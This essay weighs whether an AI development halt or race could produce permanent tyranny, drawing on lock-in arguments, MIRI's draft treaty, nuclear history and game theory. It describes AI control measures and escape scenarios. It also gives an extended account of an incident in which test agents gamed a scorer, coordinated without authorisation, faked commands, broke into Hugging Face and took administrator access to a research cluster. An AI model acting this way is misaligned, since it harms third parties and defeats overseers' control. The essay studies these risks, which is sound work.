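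80,000 Hours puts the risk lower, at about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. It multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group will then attempt it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's risk comes to about 0.5 percent per century if it is spread evenly over his thousand years. The 5 percent chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be too low if people stopped worrying about the problem.

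### How AI could make a regime permanent

Caplan was writing long before AI could do much of the work of a government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do all of that work. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that once AGI exists, a sufficiently powerful institution could pursue almost any fixed goal for millions of years. It would have to preserve its goals, have them carried out faithfully, and defend itself. The institution need not be a tyranny, since a democracy could use the same methods to protect the right to vote.

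Constitutions and holy books preserve goals badly, because later readers have to guess what the writers would have thought about situations they never imagined. A regime with AGI could instead teach an AI system its founders' aims in great detail, question the system about difficult cases, and keep a copy. It could then run the copy and ask for its judgement whenever a new dilemma arose.

Computers can also prevent the small errors that accumulate when people pass on beliefs to their children. If a computer stores three copies of a file, and each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at a given point, going by the majority reduces the chance of an error there to about three in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million. Keeping the copies on different continents would protect them from fires and earthquakes.

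This would solve the problem of succession. Stalin's successors had different views from his, whereas the stored mind would make the same judgements after a thousand years as on its first day.

The regime would also need someone to act on those judgements. Past dictators depended on soldiers, police and officials, who had their own families, ambitions and doubts. AI agents could do these jobs, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think developers could eventually make them far more reliable than people. Developers can test an AI agent in many simulated crises, including ones meant to tempt it into betrayal, and they may learn to read its intentions from its internal computations.

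The main difficulty is drift. An agent has to learn new things in order to do its job, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions:

- The regime could frequently reset its agents to an earlier state that it had thoroughly tested.
- Agents that had learned less, and so had had less opportunity to drift, could supervise those that had learned more.
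- For important decisions, the regime could start up many fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and compare their answers.
- If some argument kept turning agents against the founding goals, the regime could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme case it could stop all philosophical and technological progress.

Loyal AI agents would remove the risk of mutinies, coups and officials who no longer believe in the system. In 1989 East Germany's leaders could decide against using the army, and its soldiers could have refused to shoot. A government consisting only of such agents would contain nobody likely to make either choice. A human dictator could still have a change of heart, unless the dictator had died or already handed over control.

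The regime would still have to survive disasters and enemies. Natural disasters are a minor threat, and Ord put the existential risk from them at about one in 10,000 per century. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust and destroying crops, but AI systems do not need food and could run on nuclear power.

Rebels would be a minor threat too if the regime could afford to watch everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman noted that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain. At that price, an AI guard for one person would cost nearly $90,000 a year. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, it would cost less than $100. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely, because it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction,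 forming a rival power or escaping into space.

Surveillance on this scale would prevent the rebellions that have overthrown other governments. Foreign invasion and comparison with freer countries would also stop being threats, but only because the regime is assumed to dominate the world already. A dictatorship that controlled one country with the same technology could still collapse from either cause.

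The argument also assumes that developers can solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant regime would only need to solve an easier version, because it would not need AI more intelligent than people and, without competitors, could use slow and expensive safety methods. If alignment proved impossible, they expect AI systems with goals of their own would eventually rule the world, so ordinary human politics would not continue either.

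They claim that permanent institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. Perhaps hardly anybody would want an institution they could not change later. They are most confident about preserving information and resisting disruption, and somewhat less confident that AI agents will remain loyal, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They think it more likely than not that stability could last for trillions of years, unless aliens interfere.

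A reader who accepts the argument should think permanent tyranny more likely than 80,000 Hours does. Raising its figure for technical feasibility from 25 to 90 percent, while keeping its other two figures the same, increases its overall estimate from 0.3 to 1.1 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether anyone would try to establish one and whether others could stop them.

### Objections and newer work

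*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states control people through threats, but prison and torture don't threaten a computer program. AI agents can move across borders, break the law and work against the regime, and the state may be unable to align them. Automation would also leave it with many unemployed and angry citizens. This is a serious objection to the idea that a dictator could easily use AI to stay in power. But while an unreliable AI army makes a permanent human tyranny less likely, it also makes loss of control more likely, and if the regime falls because nobody can control its AI, its subjects may not end up free.

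Many people reject the idea of a permanent tyranny simply because nothing in history has ever been permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but then settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that constant change can end. MacAskill thinks it might because advanced AI could change three things that have been true of rulers so far: they have died, they have been unable to choose the next generation's values, and the institutions they left behind have stopped serving their aims.

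MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime might be less stable than he suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people have partly selfish goals, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin might also want to be in charge. A regime would probably be more stable if it used AI agents that had no such ambitions.

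His other example is more worrying. If a regime could design its future subjects, it could make them want to obey. It would then need neither surveillance nor terror, and there would be no equivalent of the walls and jammed radio stations that Hook cited as evidence of Soviet insecurity. Its subjects would be very unlikely to overthrow it, though whether their lives would be bad is a separate question.

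*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI might let governments make threats they could not take back, such as a commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating also hurts their own country. A regime could make Hook's ultimatum in the same way. A town sheltering rebels might hope that a human officer would refuse to destroy it, but not if the regime had handed the decision to a machine and made the order impossible to cancel.

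A regime can tighten its control with much less advanced technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that already help governments control people, many of which are neither advanced nor very accurate. In both democracies and dictatorships, it finds centralised personal data, too much reliance on automated decisions, links between civilian and military systems, and weak oversight. These shared features are evidence that a future dictator could inherit useful tools from an elected government, but not that the dictator's rule would be permanent, because today's systems still depend on human staff and every government that uses them has rivals.

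### How small the yearly risk must be

A regime can last for a very long time without being invulnerable, but only if its chance of collapsing in any given year is extremely small. If this chance is always *p*, whatever happened in earlier years, the probability that the regime survives for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
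|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

A regime with a 1 percent risk of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting seventy years, roughly as long as the Soviet Union survived, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand. To have a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to one in 100 million. History is a poor guide to such small risks because no totalitarian regime has lasted long enough to show whether its yearly risk was 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, although the difference is enormous over a thousand years.

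Someone who is unsure of a tyranny's yearly risk of falling will underestimate its chance of lasting if they average the possible risks. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a new world tyranny has a 1 percent yearly risk of falling, and a 10 percent chance that its risk is only 0.001 percent. The average is about 0.9 percent, which would give the regime roughly a one in 8,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct answer is about one in ten, because the regime is almost certain to last that long if its yearly risk is the lower one. People who are fairly confident that a tyranny would fall should therefore pay attention to the small chance that they are wrong.

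The yearly risk of collapse could also decline. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a world government whose leaders can at first expect to hold power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and then forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that begins with a yearly risk of 1 percent and halves it every ten years has about an 82 percent chance of never collapsing, whereas one whose risk stayed at 1 percent would certainly fall eventually. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post, observed that this scenario assumes the motives of the people in power stay the same. In the Soviet Union those motives changed, and leaders who lost interest in permanent rule would stop reducing the risk.

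### Other outcomes that nobody could undo

Extinction is irreversible by definition, so the case for its permanence doesn't rely on arguments about error correction or loyal agents. But MacAskill thinks that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. He also gives about even odds that aliens will one day settle this part of the universe if no civilisation arises again on Earth. Anyone who cares about the total value of the future may therefore consider extinction somewhat less bad than it first seems, although no later civilisation would bring back the people who died or continue their cultures.

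Releasing an AI system that people cannot control may also be irreversible, for some of the same reasons that a tyranny run by AI might be. The system would not age, could store copies of itself in many countries, and could try to stop anyone from switching it off. People might be able to track down and delete a weak system that had escaped, but they would have little chance against one that controlled weapons and factories.

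Unlike extinction, a world tyranny would leave its opponents some time to act. A new world government would still depend on human officials and on technology with weaknesses, so people might be able to bring it down in its first years or decades. MacAskill warns that this period could be short, and that the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

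## How enforcing a halt could lead to tyranny

People who fear that a halt would end in tyranny usually imagine a series of steps, each of which could seem reasonable to the governments taking it. To stop AI development, governments have to control compute, which means inspecting data centres, looking for hidden chips, and punishing countries that cheat. Whoever does the punishing gains power over a technology that every industry uses, and finds reasons to keep that power after the emergency has passed.

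The AI researcher Nora Belrose raised the risk of global tyranny in the 2023 debate and thought it was enough to make a worldwide pause do more harm than good. She also doubted that governments would ever agree to a pause, because each could gain by staying out or cheating. Both problems could occur together, since a ban that fails to hold can still oppress people. Drug laws have filled prisons without ending the drug trade, and controls on AI could likewise burden ordinary people while a determined government evaded them.

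Matthew Barnett (2023), who is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher, set out the sequence in more detail in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but argued against one lasting decades. He thought it could plausibly survive only under "a global police state", though he called this conclusion uncertain.

### The halt that MIRI proposes

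The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published an unusually detailed plan for a halt, so readers can check these steps against actual rules. In 2025 Barnett and Scher proposed that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and decide later whether to use it. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty. The halt might last decades, until developers could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

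The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and computing power in H100s, a common NVIDIA AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |
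| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal if American and Chinese inspectors approve it and it uses only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Legal without approval |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Legal only in a monitored facility |
| Running existing AI models | Legal |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |
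| Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery | Legal |

These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would ban new models trained with even a tenth of that computation, though people could keep using existing ones.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor data centres and adjust the limits. The two governments would also use their own intelligence agencies to check each other.

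### Finding the chips

Governments can stop AI development by controlling chips only if progress depends on large numbers of chips and governments can find them. Both conditions largely hold today. Scher and colleagues point out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a type of machine needed to produce them. They think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

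The limit of 16 H100s would therefore be hard to enforce. The limit was set at 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, and because few private individuals own one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspecting the buildings that house such clusters would burden their owners, but would hardly give a government the means to oppress a population.

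The danger grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 16 in about six years and a single chip in less than nine. Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computation has also halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that raised hardware prices by 1,000 percent might lose its effect within about a decade. Governments would then have to let the halt fail or start checking what people do on their own computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable.

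One proposal for a halt would also ban research into better training methods and chips, which would let people build dangerous AI with less hardware. Without those improvements, dangerous AI would continue to require large data centres, and inspectors could leave everyone else alone. The research ban is thus the proposal's main protection against a much more intrusive halt, but it also requires governments to police ideas.

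### Watching the researchers

The number of people governments would have to watch depends on who could make a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A footnote suggests that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

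Matthew Barnett objects that progress in algorithms comes mostly from small experiments and published insights. To stop it, governments would need an unprecedented monitoring system and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech.

The United States has imposed similar restrictions while remaining a democracy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Until 1996 the US government also used its arms-export rules to limit the spread of encryption. But few people ever needed to know how to design a bomb, whereas universities all over the world teach machine learning. Enforcing a halt would resemble the control of weapons scientists if it meant tracking 5,000 specialists, but it would resemble the police state that Matthew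 Barnett describes if it meant tracking ten million programmers.

Nick Bostrom considered this problem for technology in general in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asked what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. No government could have stopped every angry or deranged person from trying, and cities would probably not have survived. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. So far nobody has drawn a ball that destroys civilisation by default, but this may have been luck.

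Bostrom identified two weaknesses that would leave the world exposed to a sufficiently dangerous invention. Governments cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing something most people think terrible, and countries have no reliable way to stop one another. If such an invention appeared, survival might require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that computers would monitor for suspicious behaviour. Officers could listen in and send the police. He knew that a tyrant could use the same system, and he presented it as something survival might require, not as something to build immediately. Matthew Barnett quotes the passage as a nightmare that a long pause might bring about.

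The two weaknesses need different remedies. As long as only a company or a state with thousands of chips can train dangerous AI, governments mainly need to control one another, and a treaty may be enough. If a student could train it in a bedroom, governments would need something much closer to the freedom tag. MIRI is betting that a research ban can keep the world in the first situation for decades. If the ban fails to do so, governments that accept MIRI's view of the danger would be under great pressure to extend surveillance to everyone.

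### Chips and uranium

The pseudonymous writer dsj, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, rejects the comparison that supporters of a halt often make with the control of nuclear materials. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that a power station's uranium does not end up in a bomb without needing to know what anyone does with the electricity. But the same AI chips can help to design a drug, write a love letter or train a dangerous model, so an inspector has to look at the computation itself. dsj spent months searching for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

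The draft treaty contains a partial answer. With current methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a large model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones. They could also measure its power use. They could do both without reading what users write.

This works only as long as existing models are safe to run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also need to know what people are asking it to do. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on the use of models would be more invasive, but they judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously require them. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A halt that began now would probably have to be more intrusive than the one Scher and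 colleagues designed. This makes dsj's objection stronger than it was in 2025, but it is also a reason to halt sooner, before the necessary controls become even more intrusive.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the US government asked a small group of experts how the world could control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee in charge, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired its board of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, had the most influence on their report.

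The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a plan to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check compliance. If countries kept their own uranium mines and processing plants, inspectors would have to detect small thefts of material from legitimate work, and each government would suspect the others of cheating. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Under this plan, any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. MIRI's draft similarly presumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of the limits is trying to build superintelligence.

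The authority would also spread its plants among different countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own. The report relied on this balance and said little about punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties would be worthless. In June 1946 he proposed that violators face swift and certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use a veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the system of control was working.

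The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have admitted foreign inspectors to the Soviet Union, a secretive country, and put part of its economy under an authority in which the United States and its friends had a majority. The Americans would have kept their monopoly in the meantime, for an unspecified period. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and Stalin might have refused any plan that required them to stop. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

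This history supports part of the feared sequence. Within a few months, a group of practical people trying to prevent atomic war had proposed worldwide control of an industry, and Baruch then proposed punishment that no country could block. But the sequence stopped there, because the Soviet Union feared the enforcer and refused to join, and the United States did not impose the plan by force. Bertrand Russell would have taken the next step, since he was prepared to threaten war to bring the Soviet Union into an international authority.

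### Punishing countries that cheat

A halt fails if one capable country ignores it, so its supporters have to say what happens to that country. MIRI's draft begins with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence at a facility could sabotage or bomb it. The attacking country would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop when the threat was over, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government.

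Governments have already used sabotage and military force to stop nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the air strikes both countries carried out on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither led to world government. The 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates the danger better, because the United States and its allies overthrew a government over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

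The Executive Council would review each attack, but it would need consensus to condemn one or to approve a surprise inspection. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to take the veto away from the strongest countries, whereas MIRI's draft gives one to each of them. These vetoes make it easier to imagine both countries signing, and no world police force could give orders to either. But they also weaken enforcement against the two countries most able to break the rules.

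Other countries would have much less protection. MIRI argues that a halt could work without worldwide membership if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might be reckless and that a treaty would need enforcement. This would not require a world state, but Brazil or India could be subject to rules that the United States and China had written and could enforce by bombing. That would be a limited form of domination, and it would become a global tyranny only if the two powers used their position to control much more than AI.

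Supporters of a halt also point out that decades of controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have not produced a tyranny. This is good evidence that international inspectors do not gradually become world rulers. People do not live in fear of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, even though it runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities around the world.

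But those controls have failed repeatedly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built bombs, and North Korea left it and did the same. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The world has survived these failures so far. Scher and colleagues think it could not survive the creation of even one superintelligence, so they want a treaty that never fails. Past arms control shows that imperfect controls are compatible with freedom, but it is much weaker evidence about controls strict enough to prevent every violation for decades. Barnett and Scher acknowledge another difference. Most of the technologies countries have given up offered modest short-term benefits, while AI would be extremely useful right up to the point where development had to stop.

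### Who would hold the power

An enforcer that can switch off a country's AI chips could use that power for other purposes. MIRI's draft allows for equipment that would let the council remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on AI, the threat of a shutdown could make a government change its policy on trade or refugees. This could lead to tyranny only if countries could not do without the chips and the people controlling the switch agreed on how to abuse it.

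The second condition is hard to meet while two rivals share control. The United States and China would have to conspire, or one would have to overpower the other. As long as they obeyed their own ban, a halt would also deny both of them the advanced AI most likely to make a tyranny permanent. But the enforcer might cheat, since it would know where all the large clusters were and would have disarmed most of its competitors. This is why it matters that inspectors from both countries have to be present at the same training runs.

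MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's report calls the risk of authoritarian lock-in "relatively low" if countries build the off switch together, and more severe if one country imposes a halt after winning the race. The comparison is convincing, but the low rating is less so, because Barnett and Scher themselves rated the risk under a halt as middling. They also list how to protect an off switch from people trying to seize power as an unanswered research question.

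dsj raises a different problem, which shared control does not solve. Even if no world government ever appeared, each country would need an agency with authority over its own data centres and researchers, and a leader who wanted to destroy democracy at home could use it. China's government, which already censors and monitors its citizens, would gain another reason to do so. One country's dictatorship would still have foreign rivals. If many countries went the same way, however, fewer free ones would remain to resist the next step.

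An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute gives the example of a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance of that happening within a century is about 63 percent (the essay mistakenly says 37). The essay adds that strong international institutions could become a world state in all but name, and that voters might not notice until it was too late.

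The same essay argues that global problems don't require a world government. A few major powers can often solve them by agreement, as countries did in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That supports MIRI's preference for a treaty. But industry found substitutes for most of those chemicals, and no country could have become richer than all the others by continuing to make them. Matthew Barnett thinks a country that broke an AI ban might become that rich. He compares the problem to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though the rewards for becoming one are far smaller.

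### Whether the powers would end

In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel used the Christian figure of the Antichrist, a deceiver who comes to rule the world, to describe how a world tyranny might win public support. He suggested that such a ruler would rise today by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. On this view, people who want to stop dangerous science make it easier for such a ruler to take power, whatever their intentions. Thiel has traced the idea back to *One World or None*, a 1946 film in which American atomic scientists presented world government as the only alternative to destruction.

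Fear does help governments to take new powers, and Thiel is right that people might welcome a tyranny that protected them. But his argument fits poorly with what happened in 1946. Hiroshima had recently been bombed, famous scientists were calling for world government, and the United States was offering to put atomic energy under international control, yet the great powers kept their sovereignty. His argument also gives no way to tell a false alarm from a true one, because someone who had discovered a real danger would also talk about it constantly and ask governments to make people safe.

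Governments do not always keep emergency powers. Britain introduced identity cards and food rationing during the Second World War and had abolished both by 1954. The Cato Institute essay argues that central governments tend to expand during crises, and cites the United States, Canada and Australia. All three became more centralised but remained democracies.

A halt could be harder to end than wartime rationing, because no armistice would mark the end of the danger. Matthew Barnett points out that if developers had to prove a new system safe, they might fail for decades, since a deceptive AI could hide its intentions from examiners. Chips might also improve during the pause, so lifting it would cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and fear of that jump would be a reason to extend the pause. He cites Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months after the Fukushima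 accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its nuclear power plants. He put the chance of AI restrictions lasting more than ten years with no fixed end date at 10 to 50 percent.

A permanent restriction is not necessarily oppressive. Germans who disliked the closure of the nuclear plants could vote against it, complain about it in the newspapers or move to France. Matthew Barnett's examples show that a halt might outlast its purpose, which would be harmful if AI could have cured diseases in the meantime, but not that the officials enforcing it would take over the rest of political life. To do that, the officials would also have to escape the control of elections, courts and rival governments.

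MIRI's draft treaty would make a halt hard to end. It has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. World leaders could add further conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but either the United States or China could veto any relaxation. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, though it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues included these barriers so that a reckless government could not easily restart the race, but they would also let either the United States or China prolong the halt after everyone else had concluded that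 it was no longer necessary.

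## How racing could lead to catastrophe or tyranny

An AI race might protect a country from a hostile rival, as nuclear deterrence did, but it could also produce a tyrant. Developers who rush may build AI that nobody can control. If they keep control, the winner of the race may have more power than any earlier government and little reason to give it up.

### Less time for testing

A company that spends three months testing a new AI model gives its rivals three months to catch up. With a year's lead it would still be ahead, but with a lead of a few weeks it could fall behind. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues built a mathematical model in which competitors skimp on safety under this pressure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make the problem worse.

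Time spent on testing sets a company back further once AI does much of the research. If AI makes research five times as fast, a company loses as much progress in three months of testing as it used to lose in fifteen. People also understand less of what they are testing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer reliably monitor it, and that a powerful model could escape before its training is complete. Testing a model only just before release would not prevent such an escape.

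Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country can win a race outright only under the conditions that make AI hardest to control. A decisive military lead requires a very sudden improvement in AI, because rivals would keep up if it improved gradually. A sudden improvement would leave developers little time to notice that a system had the wrong aims.

### The Hugging Face incident

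In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that an agent stuck on an impossible task had begun leaving messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Other agents answered, and within a week about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

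The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They organised large projects to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

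Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 percent joined in. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. METR searched about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had faked some of their own commands, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes METR found were small trials.

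The incident was at most a partial loss of control. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they were acting on their own aims, but people eventually stopped them. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI began shutting down the test only on July 19.

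An AI system can start collecting power without wanting it for its own sake. The agents had the modest aim of passing a test, and METR found only weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. However, they also sought credentials and shared infrastructure, which are useful for almost any aim. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 66 mentioned getting hold of one or the other, although METR had no time to check this count carefully.

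METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the enormous records. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a stronger conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That may well be right about the motive,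 but it is not very reassuring, because the system still broke into another company.

The incident is weaker evidence about racing. OpenAI blames four patterns in its models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting on impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff also missed warnings. In late May, one team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. Competition makes this kind of haste more likely, but nobody has shown that it caused these mistakes.

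OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A leading company can therefore slow down mid-race if it is frightened enough. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real systems.

### Chicken and other games

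Competitors may understand these dangers and race anyway. In 1959 Bertrand Russell attacked "brinkmanship", the policy of the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles, by comparing the nuclear standoff to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. The first to swerve loses face, and if neither swerves, both die.

In the table below, each driver ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's ranking comes first.

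| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each driver does better by holding firm if the other is going to swerve, but by swerving if the other is going to hold firm. Each therefore tries to convince the other that he will never swerve, and the more convincing they both are, the closer they come to a crash.

Making the crash worse does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose a driver gains 1 point if only the other swerves, loses 1 if only he swerves, loses 10 in a crash, and gains or loses nothing if both swerve. To maximize his expected points, he should hold firm if he is more than 90 percent sure that the other will swerve. If a crash loses him 100 points, he has to be more than 99 percent sure. But he also knows that the other driver is now more afraid of crashing, which gives him reason to be surer that the other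 will swerve. According to Lackey, rational people learn from Chicken to exploit the cooperative instincts of others.

Russell thought governments might survive a few games of nuclear chicken, until losing face seemed worse to them than annihilation. Lackey mainly criticises Russell for not foreseeing that mutual deterrence would make the nuclear standoff more stable by the late 1960s. Nothing similar stabilises an AI race yet, because a country that falls behind cannot be sure it could still defend itself.

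It also differs from Chicken in that swerving may not save anyone. A driver who leaves the white line survives, but a country that stops developing AI can still perish if its rival carries on and loses control. Researchers have therefore proposed other games:

| Outcome for country A | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B pauses | 4 | 4 | 3 |
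| A pauses, B races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A's best reply | Do the opposite of B | Always race | Do the same as B |

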